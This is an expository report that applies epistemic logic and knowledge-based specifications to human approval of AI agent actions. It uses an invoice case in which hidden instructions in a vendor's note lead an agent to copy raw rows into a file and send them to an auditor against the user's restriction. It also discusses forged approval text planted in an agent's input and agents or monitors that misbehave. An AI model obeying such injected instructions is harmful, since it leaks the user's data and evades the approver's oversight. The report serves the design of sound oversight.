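# Knowledge-based specifications for approval: requiring overseers to know the relevant facts before they approve

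## What it means for someone in a system to know a fact

A knowledge-based specification is a condition on what the participants in a system, whether people or machines, must know when they act. Computer scientists developed the idea for networks of computers that exchange messages. It also applies to the oversight of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to read documents, write files and send messages on a user's behalf. These agents commonly pause before a consequential step and ask a person to approve it. Under a knowledge requirement, that person (the approver) may approve the step only if he or she knows its material consequences. How strict this rule is depends on what "knows" means. Computer scientists define the word precisely, and their definition differs from everyday usage in several ways.

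*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an approver could easily make the wrong decision. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because of how the agent built the file several steps earlier.

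A model of this case needs only one uncertainty, which is whether report.csv holds summary totals or raw invoice rows. Sending summary totals is fine, but sending raw invoice rows breaks the user's restriction. The approver has to answer the request without having opened the file.

### Runs, local states and the definition

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) compactly describes the standard model. A global state records everything relevant at one instant. It contains a local state for each party, which is the information the party has at that moment and can act on, and a state of the environment, which covers everything outside the local states. (Logicians call the parties "agents", but this report uses "party" to avoid confusion with the AI agent.) A run is one complete possible history, formally a function that assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and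 so on. A system is the set of all runs that the model counts as possible. A point is a pair $(r,t)$ of a run and a time.

The invoice case needs two runs. In both, the user states the restriction at time 0, the agent writes report.csv at time 1, and the request reaches the approver at time 2. The agent writes totals in $r_{tot}$ and raw rows in $r_{raw}$. The agent's local state includes what it wrote, but the approver's local state contains only what has appeared on the approver's screen.

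Two points are indistinguishable to a party if the party has the same local state at both. A party knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point of the system that the party cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, with $h$ for the approver, $R$ for the system, $r_h(t)$ for the approver's local state at $(r,t)$, and $\models$ for "makes true":

$$(R,r,t)\models K_h\varphi \;\text{ iff }\; (R,r',t')\models\varphi \text{ for every point } (r',t') \text{ of } R \text{ with } r'_h(t')=r_h(t).$$

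Suppose the screen shows only the file name and the recipient. The approver then has the same local state at time 2 in both runs. Let $T$ stand for "report.csv holds summary totals only". $T$ is true at $(r_{tot},2)$ and false at $(r_{raw},2)$, and the approver cannot tell these points apart, so $K_hT$ and $K_h\neg T$ are false at both points. The approver does not know whether the file holds only totals, even in the run where it does.

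The interface could also display how the agent made the file. In Hossain and colleagues' interface, a trusted monitor records the operations the agent carries out, not the agent's account of them. In the raw-rows run, the screen shows "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." If the monitor is accurate in every run, that sentence never appears in the totals run. The approver's local states then differ between the two runs, and the approver knows $T$ in one and $\neg T$ in the other.

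| What the screen shows | In the totals run | In the raw-rows run | Does the approver know whether the file holds totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name and recipient | report.csv, auditor | report.csv, auditor | No |
| Data the agent drew on | invoice rows | invoice rows | No |
| Steps that produced the file | rows summed, totals written | rows copied unchanged | Yes |

The middle row shows a mistake that designers can easily make. Totals are sums of invoice rows, so a bare list of sources is the same in both runs. The list gives the approver more information but no more knowledge about $T$, because information helps only if it differs between the situations the approver needs to tell apart.

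The same thing happens when there are several facts to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who will feed the hens only if there is no dog in the yard. She can hear the yard but cannot see it. A hen there always clucks, and a dog there never barks. The hen and the dog may each be present or absent, which makes four possible situations, and Zoe can only tell the two with a hen from the two without. She therefore knows whether there is a hen but not whether there is a dog, which is the fact she needs for her decision. Similarly, an approver whose prompt clearly shows the recipient but omits the file's contents knows who will receive the file but not what is in it.

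The definition compares points across times as well as across runs. Suppose there is a third run in which the agent writes totals, the screen correctly describes them, and the agent then overwrites the file with raw rows while the screen stays the same. If nothing in the approver's local state marks the change, the approver looking at that screen no longer knows $T$, even in the honest run, because that run looks the same to them as the third run after the overwrite. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact action that the approver reviewed and repeat the check if the action's details change, which is one way to exclude the third run.

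What a party knows depends on which runs the system contains, so excluding runs can give a party knowledge it would otherwise lack. Moses gives the example of Alice, who sends Bob a message at time 1 that he receives at time 2. If messages can get lost in some runs, Alice does not know at time 2 that her message has arrived. If every message arrives in exactly one step in every run, she does know, although the run she is in is the same. Similarly, if a modeller forgets about hidden instructions and leaves $r_{raw}$ out of the system, $K_hT$ becomes true even when the screen shows only a file name. A claim that an approver knows something is therefore only as reliable as the modeller's list of things that could have gone wrong. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, which uses the same framework, presents this as a merit of the method, because translating rules into a set of runs, though not always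 straightforward, forces the modeller to think about which features of the system matter.

The modeller also has to decide what goes into a local state. The rule of thumb in Moses is to include whatever information the party may use when it chooses an action. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, compare two natural choices. One gives each party its complete history, so it never forgets. The other uses only its current state, so different pasts can lead to the same state and the party can lose knowledge it once had. The choice matters for a human approver, who may have read "summary totals only" an hour ago and since forgotten it. Under the complete-history model, the approver still counts as knowing the restriction. In the invoice case, the approval screen repeats the user's words, so whether the approver knows the restriction does not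 depend on memory.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Whatever a party knows in this sense is true. The party's actual point is always one of the points with the same local state, so a fact that holds at all of them holds there. In symbols, $K_h\varphi\Rightarrow\varphi$. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom and note that philosophers usually use it to distinguish knowledge from belief. An approver who is confident that report.csv holds totals, when it holds raw rows, has a false belief. An approver who sees only the file name and correctly guesses "totals" does not know it either, because the screen looks the same in the other run, where that guess is wrong.

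Saying that a party knows a fact is shorthand for a relation between the party's state and the rest of the system, and does not imply that the party has a mind. Moses calls this definition "completely external" and illustrates it with a bed lamp. A switch in the OFF position knows that the lamp is not lit, because the lamp is dark in every run where the switch is off. A switch in the ON position knows that the lamp is lit only if the system contains no run with a burnt-out bulb. The designer, not the switch, reasons with these statements. As Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) write in *What Can Machines Know?*, a process cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense.

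The definition does not fit people well in at least two respects. First, it implies that a party knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation, whereas real approvers often miss consequences. Second, it implies that a party always knows when it does not know something. If the approver does not know $T$, then the approver does not know $T$ at any of the indistinguishable points either, and so knows that he or she does not know it. Real approvers often overlook their own ignorance.

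The idealisation is still useful because it errs in a known direction, by overstating what the approver knows. If the approver's information does not determine what is in the file, no amount of care, training or intelligence will let them know it, and the design of the screen is enough to make a knowledge requirement fail. A positive result is weaker. If a log of twelve steps determines the contents of report.csv and the approver has the whole log in front of them, they know the contents by definition, perhaps without having worked anything out. This is implicit knowledge, whereas explicit knowledge is what a party can establish by a method it can actually carry out.

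The definition has its roots in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the modern logic of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work and credits Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) with interpreting it through possible worlds: a person knows a fact if it holds in every world compatible with what that person knows. Hintikka's account does not specify where the worlds come from. In a paper first presented in 1984, Halpern and Moses used the points of a distributed computer system as the worlds, with a party's information determining which points it cannot rule out. They credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting particular versions of this approach. Under this definition, the system's runs and local states fully determine what each party knows.

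Their motive was practical, since designers of communication protocols already reasoned that a sender knows a packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement, but avoided the word "know" in their formal proofs. The approach had a textbook by 1995, *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. Its opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, explains that they "ascribe" knowledge to the parties because the parties need not compute it, and it ascribes knowledge even to wires.

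### Conditions on runs and conditions on systems

Most specifications are conditions that an inspector could check on a single run of the system, given a full record of that run. "No raw invoice rows ever reach the auditor" is a safety property, which rules out a bad event, and "The auditor eventually receives the totals" is a liveness property, which requires a good one. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, calls such conditions run-based. Each one picks out a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to that set.

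Halpern gives a different kind of example, a database with this instruction: when a user asks whether $\varphi$ is true, answer "Yes" if you know $\varphi$, "No" if you know $\neg\varphi$, and "I don't know" otherwise. Suppose a user asks whether report.csv holds totals, the database answers "Yes", and the file does hold totals. The database should still have answered "I don't know" if there is another possible run in which it has the same entries but the file holds raw rows. The record of the first run can't show this mistake, because it doesn't include the other run. The instruction is a condition on the whole system, which Halpern calls a knowledge-based specification. Formally, such a specification is a set of systems. A run-based specification is the special case where the set consists of the systems whose runs all pass the test.

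Two systems can each satisfy a knowledge requirement while the system that combines their runs violates it. This can't happen with a run-based specification, which checks each run separately. Suppose the approver may approve only if he or she knows whether report.csv holds totals or raw rows, and suppose the approver sees only the file name and always approves. In a system whose only run is $r_{tot}$, where the file holds totals, the approver satisfies the rule because the file holds totals in every possible run, so he or she knows that it does. In a system whose only run is $r_{raw}$, where the file holds raw rows, the approver likewise knows what the file holds, and the rule alone doesn't forbid approving raw rows. If a system contains both runs, the rule fails in each of them, even though neither run has changed, because the approver sees the same file name in both and can't tell which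 kind of data the file holds.

Removing runs can also break a specification that requires ignorance. "The auditor does not know the individual invoice amounts" may hold in a large system and fail in a smaller one where fewer amounts are possible. Such conditions are common. Halpern quotes the computer scientist Murray Mazer, who pointed out that any requirement to keep a value private to one process is about knowledge, as is the requirement that each site of a database know whether it has committed a transaction. A log of past approvals therefore cannot by itself show that anyone complied with a knowledge requirement, even if every approved action turned out well. An auditor of the process also has to ask what else could have been true when the approver saw the same screen.

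A knowledge-based program turns such conditions into instructions of the form "if you know this, do that", such as "if you know that the file holds only totals, approve". *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) describes these programs as specifications that ordinary programs may implement. This is because the instructions do not say how a party comes to know anything, and which runs are possible depends in turn on the results of the tests for knowledge.

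## Why "approve only what is safe" already requires knowledge

The rule "approve only what is safe" is a run-based condition that doesn't mention knowledge, but an approver guaranteed never to break it must know, at each approval, that the action is safe. Moses proved this for a wide class of systems. In those systems, adding "knows" to the rule doesn't strengthen it for such an approver.

### Knowing how and knowing that

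The study of what a party must know to act began in research on planning. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1977) combined a possible-worlds logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. In the usual example, dialling the right combination opens a locked safe, but a person who wants to open it must know the combination. On this account, someone knows how to reach a goal by a plan if they know that the plan achieves the goal and can identify each action in it. *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (Morgenstern, 1987) extended the approach to plans that include asking other people for missing information.

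*The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* later built on Morgenstern's observations. In its account, a party must know a recipe for each act it performs, and what it must know for a complex act derives from what it must know for the component acts. These conditions apply to descriptions of actions, not to the actions themselves. This matters for approval because "send report.csv" and "send the raw invoice rows" can describe the same act, and an approver may recognise it under the first description but not the second.

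Moore and Morgenstern were mainly concerned with ability. The approver in the invoice case is able to approve the file, since that takes one click, but doesn't know that the file holds only totals. Clicking doesn't require that knowledge, but being sure of never approving a forbidden file does. Moses's theorem is about the knowledge needed for that assurance.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two definitions. A fact is a necessary condition for a party's action in a system if the fact is true at every point where the party performs the action. An action is "conscious" if the party's local state determines whether the party performs it, so if the party has the same local state at two points, it acts at both or at neither. Moses (2019) calls such actions deterministic in later slides, *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*. That name is clearer, since the definition doesn't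 involve awareness.

The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, which Moses first presented in 2015, then states that if a fact is a necessary condition for a conscious action, knowing the fact is also a necessary condition for it. In symbols, with $\mathit{approve}_h$ for "the approver is approving" and $R\models$ for "true at every point of $R$":

$$\text{if } R\models \mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\varphi,\quad\text{then } R\models \mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow K_h\varphi.$$

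The proof is short. Suppose that report.csv holds only totals at every point where the approver approves.

1. Take any point at which the approver approves.
2. Take any other point at which the approver has the same local state. The local state settles whether the approver approves, so the approver approves there too.
3. The file holds only totals wherever the approver approves, so it holds only totals at this other point.
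4. The same reasoning covers every point with that local state. The file therefore holds only totals at all of them, and this is what it means for the approver to know it.

It follows from the proof that if an approver ever approves a safe file without knowing that it is safe, then they approve an unsafe file in some other possible run that looks the same to them.

Moses illustrates the theorem with a cash machine. A bank designs its machines to pay only customers whose accounts hold enough money. Alice has more than enough for her withdrawal, but the machine cannot connect to the rest of the bank, so it refuses. The bank's rule concerns Alice's account, not the machine's knowledge, but the machine still has to refuse, because a machine that paid Alice without a connection would also pay a customer with an empty account.

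The approver who sees only a file name and a recipient has the same local state in the totals run $r_{tot}$ and the raw-rows run $r_{raw}$, and so too must either approve in both or refuse in both. Approving in both breaks the user's restriction in $r_{raw}$. Refusing in both obeys it, but then the auditor never receives the totals, even from an honest agent. To approve the totals and refuse the raw rows, the approver needs a screen that differs between the two runs.

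The safety rule alone does not require anyone to build that screen, because an approver who refuses everything satisfies it. The need arises when the designer adds a liveness condition, such as "the auditor eventually receives the totals". According to Moses, a designer who wants both safety and liveness must get the necessary knowledge to the party who acts and make sure that party detects that it has this knowledge. A screen that displays a long and accurate log may give the approver the knowledge without ensuring that the approver detects it.

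### Two rules, one set of systems

Compare two rules for the invoice case, where $T$ again stands for "report.csv holds summary totals only":

- The safety rule: approve only if $T$ is true.
- The knowledge rule: approve only if you know $T$.

Any system that meets the knowledge rule also meets the safety rule, however the approver decides, because known facts are true. By the theorem, a system that meets the safety rule also meets the knowledge rule if the approver's local state determines whether he or she approves. Under that condition, exactly the same systems satisfy both rules.

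A regulator who replaces "approve only safe actions" with "approve only actions you know to be safe" has therefore not raised the standard, if "know" has its technical meaning. The new wording may still be useful advice, since it directs a designer's attention to what the approver can tell apart. Moses reports that he, Castañeda and Gonczarowski used the theorem in this way to work out what each computer in a network must know before it settles on a common value, and so found a protocol that no other protocol can strictly beat on speed. The theorem helped them meet an existing specification but did not make it more demanding.

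This is consistent with the earlier example, in which two systems each met a knowledge requirement but their combination did not. Requiring knowledge is redundant when the rule already requires the known fact to be true, but the rule in that example required the approver to know *whether* the file holds totals. Without the word "know", the requirement becomes "the file holds totals or it does not", which is always true and restricts nobody.

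The equivalence also depends on using knowledge rather than belief. *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the theorem as a rule of inference in a logic where beliefs may be false. If a fact that depends only on a party's local state, such as "the approver is approving", always implies some condition, then it also implies that the party believes the condition. An approver who approves only safe actions therefore believes that each of them is safe. The converse fails because beliefs can be wrong. "Approve only what you believe to be safe" is a weaker rule than "approve only what is safe", and an approver misled by a false report can follow it while sending raw rows to the auditor.

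### The approver who reads nothing

One consequence of the theorem makes the knowledge rule look almost worthless as a test of oversight. We can modify the invoice example by deleting $r_{raw}$, so that $r_{tot}$ is the only run, and reducing the screen to a notice that a request is waiting, with no file name, recipient or history. The approver clicks "approve" as soon as the notice appears.

Every point where the notice is on the screen belongs to $r_{tot}$, so the approver knows $T$ by definition. The system meets the knowledge rule, even though the approver has read nothing about the file and would have clicked no matter what the file contained.

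A modeller can leave out $r_{raw}$ through carelessness or simply by building the system in the usual way. In the standard construction, which Moses describes, the system consists of all the runs of a given protocol, so the parties follow the protocol in every run that counts as possible. If the agent's protocol is to sum the invoice rows and write the totals, no run contains a file of raw rows. An agent that obeys hidden instructions in a vendor's note has departed from its protocol. Computer scientists call parties that may depart from their protocols in arbitrary ways "byzantine", and according to *Communication Modalities* (2024), the standard analysis of knowledge in distributed systems did not cover them until recently. A modeller who uses the standard construction without adding such departures therefore excludes the cases for which people want an approver.

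The model might also be right to leave out $r_{raw}$, if the agent really is so reliable that it never writes raw rows. The approver's "knowledge" is then true of the system, but the agent alone makes the system safe, so removing the approver would change nothing. Under the knowledge rule, better agents make it easier for inattentive approvers to comply, and an approver who reads every line gets the same verdict as one who reads none. One repair is to judge the approver's knowledge against a wider set of runs that includes bad proposals, even if the actual agent never makes them.

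### Slips, chance and cancelled approvals

The equivalence holds only if the approver's local state determines whether they approve, and for human approvers it does not always do so. An approver who means to refuse may press the wrong button, even though their local state just before the slip is the same as that of someone who refuses successfully. "The approver is approving" is trivially a necessary condition for approving, but the approver does not know it at the moment of the slip. The theorem's conclusion therefore fails for that fact.

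Slips usually break the safety rule as well as the knowledge rule. If the same slip can happen whichever file the agent has attached, then in some run the approver approves raw rows. An approver who tosses a coin breaks both rules for the same reason. A system can follow the safety rule while breaking the knowledge rule only when something outside the approver's local state links the approval to the contents of the file.

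A filter can create such a link. Suppose both runs are possible, the approver sees only the file name and always clicks "approve", and software silently cancels the approval if the file holds raw rows. Approvals then take effect only in $r_{tot}$, so the system meets the safety rule. But the approver has the same local state in $r_{raw}$, where the click has no effect, so the approver does not know $T$ and the system breaks the knowledge rule.

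| What keeps raw rows from the auditor | What the approver sees | Does the approver know $T$ when an approval takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The approver refuses files of raw rows | Steps that produced the file | Yes |
| The agent never writes raw rows | Notice of a request | Yes |
| A filter stops requests to send raw rows before they reach the approver | Notice of a request | Yes |
| A filter silently cancels approvals of raw rows | Notice of a request | No |

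All four arrangements meet the safety rule, but the approver checks anything only in the first. The two arrangements with filters protect the auditor equally well, and the approver is equally uninformed in both, yet only one satisfies the knowledge rule. The result depends on where the filter is placed, not on how much the approver has learned about the file.

A fixed policy does not guarantee that an approver's local state determines whether it approves, because the approver may be absent or may not get a turn to act. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) accounts for this by stating that a party with a deterministic protocol takes the same action at two points with the same local state if it is active at both. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover systems without this guarantee and protocols that leave some choices open.

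The theorem also assumes that the necessary condition holds without exception. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, show that when a rule allows a small rate of failure, an agent can follow it and still act while certain that the condition is false. In their example, Alice and Bob must try to fire together, and when Alice fires, Bob must be firing too with probability at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which gets lost with probability 0.1, and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if at least one message arrives, and either way he sends Alice a reply saying whether he will fire. At least one message arrives with probability 0.99, so the protocol meets the rule. But with probability $0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009$, both of Alice's messages get lost and Bob's "No" gets through, and Alice fires although she is certain that Bob will not.

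An approval rule with a quota has the same gap. If 95 percent of approved files must contain only totals, an approver can meet the quota and still occasionally approve a file they know contains raw rows. A probabilistic version of the theorem concerns the approver's average degree of belief and does not rule out individual approvals of this kind.

### Chains of approval

Approving report.csv does not send it. The agent, or some other program, sends it afterwards, and the user wants this to happen only after an approval. Moses calls a sequence of actions "ordered" if each party acts only when the previous party has already acted. He proves that such sequences need nested knowledge, meaning knowledge about what another party knows. In the invoice case, the agent must know that the approver knows that the file is safe:

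$$K_aK_hT^{*}.$$

The theorem requires a fact that stays true once it is true, and "report.csv holds only totals" can stop being true if the agent overwrites the file. $T^{*}$ is instead the fact that the exact version attached to the request holds only totals, which no later edit can change. The theorem also requires that the parties remember having acted, for which one stored bit is enough, and that each party's local state determines whether it acts.

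The reasoning applies the original theorem twice. The approver approves only if $T^{*}$ is true, so an approver who has approved knows $T^{*}$. The agent sends only if the approver has approved, so an agent that sends knows that the approver has approved. Since an approver who has approved knows $T^{*}$ in every run, the agent also knows that the approver knows $T^{*}$. If a mail server releases the message only after the agent has sent it, the server must know that the agent knows that the approver knows $T^{*}$, and each further step in the chain adds another layer of knowledge.

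The agent needs an approval signal that appears only if the approver has approved. Suppose the agent sends the file whenever its input contains the words "the user has approved this", and an attacker can put those words in a vendor's note. If the agent cannot tell a real approval from a forged one, its local state is the same after either, so in some run it sends the file without any approval. If the agent may ignore the approval signal, approval no longer has to come before sending, and the designer has to give the final step to a program that the attacker cannot influence.

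Where messages can take arbitrarily long, a chain of messages must run through the parties in order. Moses derives this from Chandy and Misra's 1986 result that parties in such systems can gain nested knowledge only through such a chain. With clocks and guaranteed delivery times, silence can also carry information. Moses describes four computers in a row that pass numbers towards the first one, each forwarding a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before. If every message takes exactly one step, the first computer knows at time 3 that no larger number is on its way, because any larger number would have arrived by then.

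Some approval systems treat a request as approved if nobody objects within, say, an hour. If objections always arrive in time, the agent learns from the silence that nobody has objected, but not that anyone knows $T^{*}$, since an approver who never opened the request would also be silent.

### Approvals that must happen together

Organisations sometimes require two people to approve a risky step. Suppose they must approve at exactly the same moment, so that neither ever approves without the other. Moses proves that they then need common knowledge of every necessary condition for approving, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Formally, $\varphi$ is common knowledge in a group $G$ if $K_{i_1}K_{i_2}\cdots K_{i_m}\varphi$ holds for every finite sequence of members of $G$.

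The infinite series comes from repeating one step. If $\varphi$ is necessary for the first person's approval, it is also necessary for the second person's, because the two approvals always occur together. By the original theorem, the second person must know $\varphi$. The second person's knowledge of $\varphi$ is therefore necessary for both approvals, so the first person must know that the second knows $\varphi$. The same reasoning applies to this new condition, and so on indefinitely.

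Common knowledge can be impossible to reach. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but cannot count on B until B's acknowledgement arrives. B cannot count on A without knowing that A received the acknowledgement. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge, and no finite number is enough. Suppose some number were enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it gets lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and by the same argument so was every earlier one. Two approvers who coordinate by unreliable email have the same problem.

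Reliable timing can help participants reach common knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems (2011)* gives an example in which two newspapers receive a secret through messages with known limits on delivery time. Both know the secret three time units after the start, and after seven units each knows that the other knows it, but it becomes common knowledge only after nine. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, simultaneity also implies common knowledge, since perfectly coordinated events are common knowledge among the participants when they occur.

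Few approval processes need strict simultaneity. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that suit actions taken within a fixed time of each other, and that parties can often attain when they cannot attain the full form. An organisation that only wants two people to check a file can avoid the problem by holding the file until both approvals have arrived. The program that releases it must then know that each approver knows $T^{*}$, but the approvers need not know anything about each other.

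## Writing the requirement as a precise formula

The rule that an approver must know the material consequences has several formal readings, and a system can meet one while failing another. Each reading below is an implication of the form "if the approver is approving, then the approver has some specified knowledge." The symbol $\Box$ ("always") means that the implication must hold at every point of the system.

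### Version 1: the approver knows that the action is safe

$$\Box(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow K_h\,\mathit{safe})$$

In the invoice case, "safe" means $T$, that report.csv holds only summary totals. The knowledge rule from the previous section is no stricter than "approve only what is safe" when the approver's local state determines the decision.

The direction of the implication matters. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) gives a standard example in which a process must acknowledge a message as soon as it knows that the message has arrived, written $\Box(K\mathit{received}\to\mathit{ack})$. If a designer copied that pattern and wrote $\Box(K_hT\Rightarrow\mathit{approve}_h)$, knowledge would trigger approval, and an approver could satisfy the rule by approving everything.

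Version 1 requires "safe" to be defined in advance and doesn't let the approver accept a known downside. Suppose the auditor turns out to need the invoice rows, and the approver is the user who set the restriction. The user still can't approve the file until someone rewrites the definition.

### Version 2: the approver knows whether each material fact holds

Let $M$ be the list of material facts. The second version requires an answer to each item on the list but doesn't require the answer to be reassuring:

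$$\Box\Big(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\bigwedge_{\varphi\in M}(K_h\varphi\lor K_h\neg\varphi)\Big)$$

The large $\bigwedge$ means "for every $\varphi$ in $M$". The two $K_h$s can't be merged into one, because $K_h(\varphi\lor\neg\varphi)$ is true of everybody, even someone who doesn't know whether $\varphi$ is true. If an item has more than two possible values, as the recipient's address does, the formula needs one $K_h$ for each value. Halpern writes "process $i$ knows the value of $x$" in the same way, as $K_i(x=0)\lor K_i(x=1)$.

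Suppose the screen shows the steps that produced report.csv. In the raw-rows run, the approver reads "rows copied unchanged", understands that the file breaks the restriction, and approves it anyway. Version 1 forbids this and version 2 permits it. Informed consent works like version 2, since a patient who understands the risks of an operation may accept them. Whether this should be permitted depends on the approver. A user who approves the raw rows is lifting their own restriction, but an employee who approves them on the user's behalf is breaking it, so the employee's approval must satisfy version 1 as well.

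Version 1 doesn't imply version 2 either. Suppose sending the file is safe if it holds only totals or if the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The legal department might tell the approver that at least one of these is true without saying which. The approver then knows that sending is safe, but doesn't know whether the file holds only totals.

Version 2 can also require knowledge that makes no difference to what the system does. Van der Meyden and Vardi imagine a reactor controller that must keep the temperature down and must also know when radiation reaches a critical level, so that an operator can have this information. A program that only reproduced the controller's behaviour might discard the radiation reading. Similarly, software could reproduce all of an approver's decisions without anyone knowing what was in the files.

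### Version 3: the approver knows what the action could lead to

$T$ describes the file but not what happens after the agent sends it, so an approver might know that the file holds raw rows without knowing that the auditor's address forwards everything to an outside contractor. Version 3 therefore replaces the facts on the list with outcomes, such as "someone outside the audit firm receives invoice amounts".

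The obvious formula for "sending leads to outcome $o$", the ordinary logical implication $\mathit{send}\Rightarrow\Diamond o$, is wrong because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Here $\mathit{send}$ means that the agent sends the file next, and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Suppose a second person must also approve the file, so the first approver knows that the agent won't send it next. The first approver then knows that the implication is true, whatever the file contains.

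*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) gives an example where the same mistake makes a program impossible to follow. A sender should stop sending a bit once it knows that the receiver will get the bit even if the sender stays silent. If the sender is about to send, "if I stay silent, the bit will arrive" is true because its first part is false, so the program requires the sender to stay silent. If the sender never sends, it knows that the bit won't arrive, so the program requires it to send.

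They replace the implication with a counterfactual, which is true if the outcome occurs in the closest runs where the action happens. They define the closest runs as those that share the actual history up to now, contain the action next, and have everyone following their protocols afterwards. This last condition matters for approval. If invoice amounts become public only when one of the auditor's employees breaks the firm's rules, publication doesn't count as a consequence of sending the file unless the modeller also includes runs with such misconduct.

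The approver must also have the knowledge before the action. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish knowing beforehand that a program will produce a result from knowing the result once the program has finished. An approver who learns from a delivery receipt that raw rows were sent has only the second kind of knowledge. The paper's logic can express both kinds, whereas the logic it extends could express only the second. The researchers also translate such formulas into a form that existing solvers can check automatically, although their programming language has no loops.

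One more trap appears when an action can turn out in several ways. Suppose the mail server sometimes loses messages. Sending raw rows then never *guarantees* that the auditor receives them, and an approver who knows about the server knows this without looking at the file. The formula should instead ask whether the outcome is possible. Let $\mathit{could}(o)$ mean that $o$ follows in at least one of the closest runs in which the agent sends the file, and let $O$ be the list of outcomes. Version 3 is then:

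$$\Box\Big(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\bigwedge_{o\in O}(K_h\,\mathit{could}(o)\lor K_h\neg\mathit{could}(o))\Big)$$

The auditor could receive raw rows if the file holds them, but not if it holds totals, so the approver must know which it holds.

### Knowledge that rests on assuming good behaviour

An approver who reads nothing can still meet all three versions if the system contains no run in which the agent misbehaves. Evaluating the formula in a wider system that includes such runs fixes this.

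Halpern and Moses need a wider system for a different reason, since counterfactuals concern runs that the actual protocol never produces. Their system includes every run that some protocol could generate in the same surroundings, so parties no longer know that everyone follows the actual protocol. To recover something similar, Halpern and Moses rank the actual protocol's runs as the most plausible and define a party's beliefs as whatever holds in the most plausible runs compatible with its local state. As long as everyone follows the protocol, these beliefs are true and match what the parties knew in the narrow system. In the wider system, the approver who reads nothing believes that report.csv holds totals but doesn't know it.

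The narrow system also has a problem with local states that never occur in it. By definition, a party in such a state knows everything, because the system has no points with that state at which a fact could be false. Suppose the approver's instruction is "approve if you know that the file holds only totals", and the approver sees a warning that appears in no run of the model. Under that model, the approver counts as knowing that the file holds only totals, so the instruction requires approval.

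Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make each party's strategy part of the global state. This lets them distinguish between what a party knows from its observations alone and what it would know if it also knew another party's strategy. In their example, an eavesdropper watches a channel. Under one strategy, the encryption program sends a secret bit combined with a key bit, and the eavesdropper learns nothing. Under another, a virus makes the channel carry the secret bit itself. If both strategies are possible, the eavesdropper can't tell what the bit on the channel means, but one who planted the virus can read the secret directly. Similarly, the approver who reads nothing can deduce $T$ only by assuming that the agent follows its honest strategy. The repaired rule doesn't count knowledge that depends on this assumption.

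The designer still has to decide which parts of the system may misbehave. Huang and van der Meyden mention that work on fault-tolerant systems commonly assumes that at most $k$ parties depart from their correct strategies. The table below applies this assumption to an agent that should write totals and a monitor that should accurately display the agent's steps.

| What may go wrong | Screen shows "rows summed" | Screen shows "rows copied" |
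|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Approver knows the file holds totals | Never appears |
| The agent misbehaves | Approver knows the file holds totals | Approver knows the file holds raw rows |
| The agent or the monitor misbehaves, but not both | Approver knows the file holds totals | Approver doesn't know |
| Both misbehave together | Approver doesn't know | Approver doesn't know |

If at most one of the agent and the monitor misbehaves, "rows summed" is still conclusive, because it can be false only if the agent is dishonest and the monitor is faulty. "Rows copied" could mean that the agent copied the rows or that the monitor is wrong. An approver can therefore safely approve totals but can't knowingly approve raw rows. If both may misbehave together, the approver can comply with any of the versions only by refusing.

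Even a very unlikely run can prevent someone from knowing a fact. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* describes a terminal that shows Alice what Bob typed, except that with a small probability $\varepsilon$ a cosmic ray replaces it with a random word. Alice never knows what Bob typed, though she is almost always right about it. Suppose that totals and raw rows are equally likely and that one screen in a thousand shows a random one of the two descriptions. The approver can then be 99.95 percent sure of the file's contents but never knows them. If the designer includes every conceivable fault, the approver can meet the rule only by refusing everything, whereas including no faults lets the approver meet it without paying attention. A sensible designer includes misbehaviour by the agent, since the approver is there to catch it, and assumes a component is reliable only if someone has checked it independently.

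### When the approver must know

The formulas require the approver to know the relevant facts at the moment of approval. A weaker rule that accepted knowledge from any earlier time would let an approver read the file in the morning, forget its contents and approve it in the afternoon.

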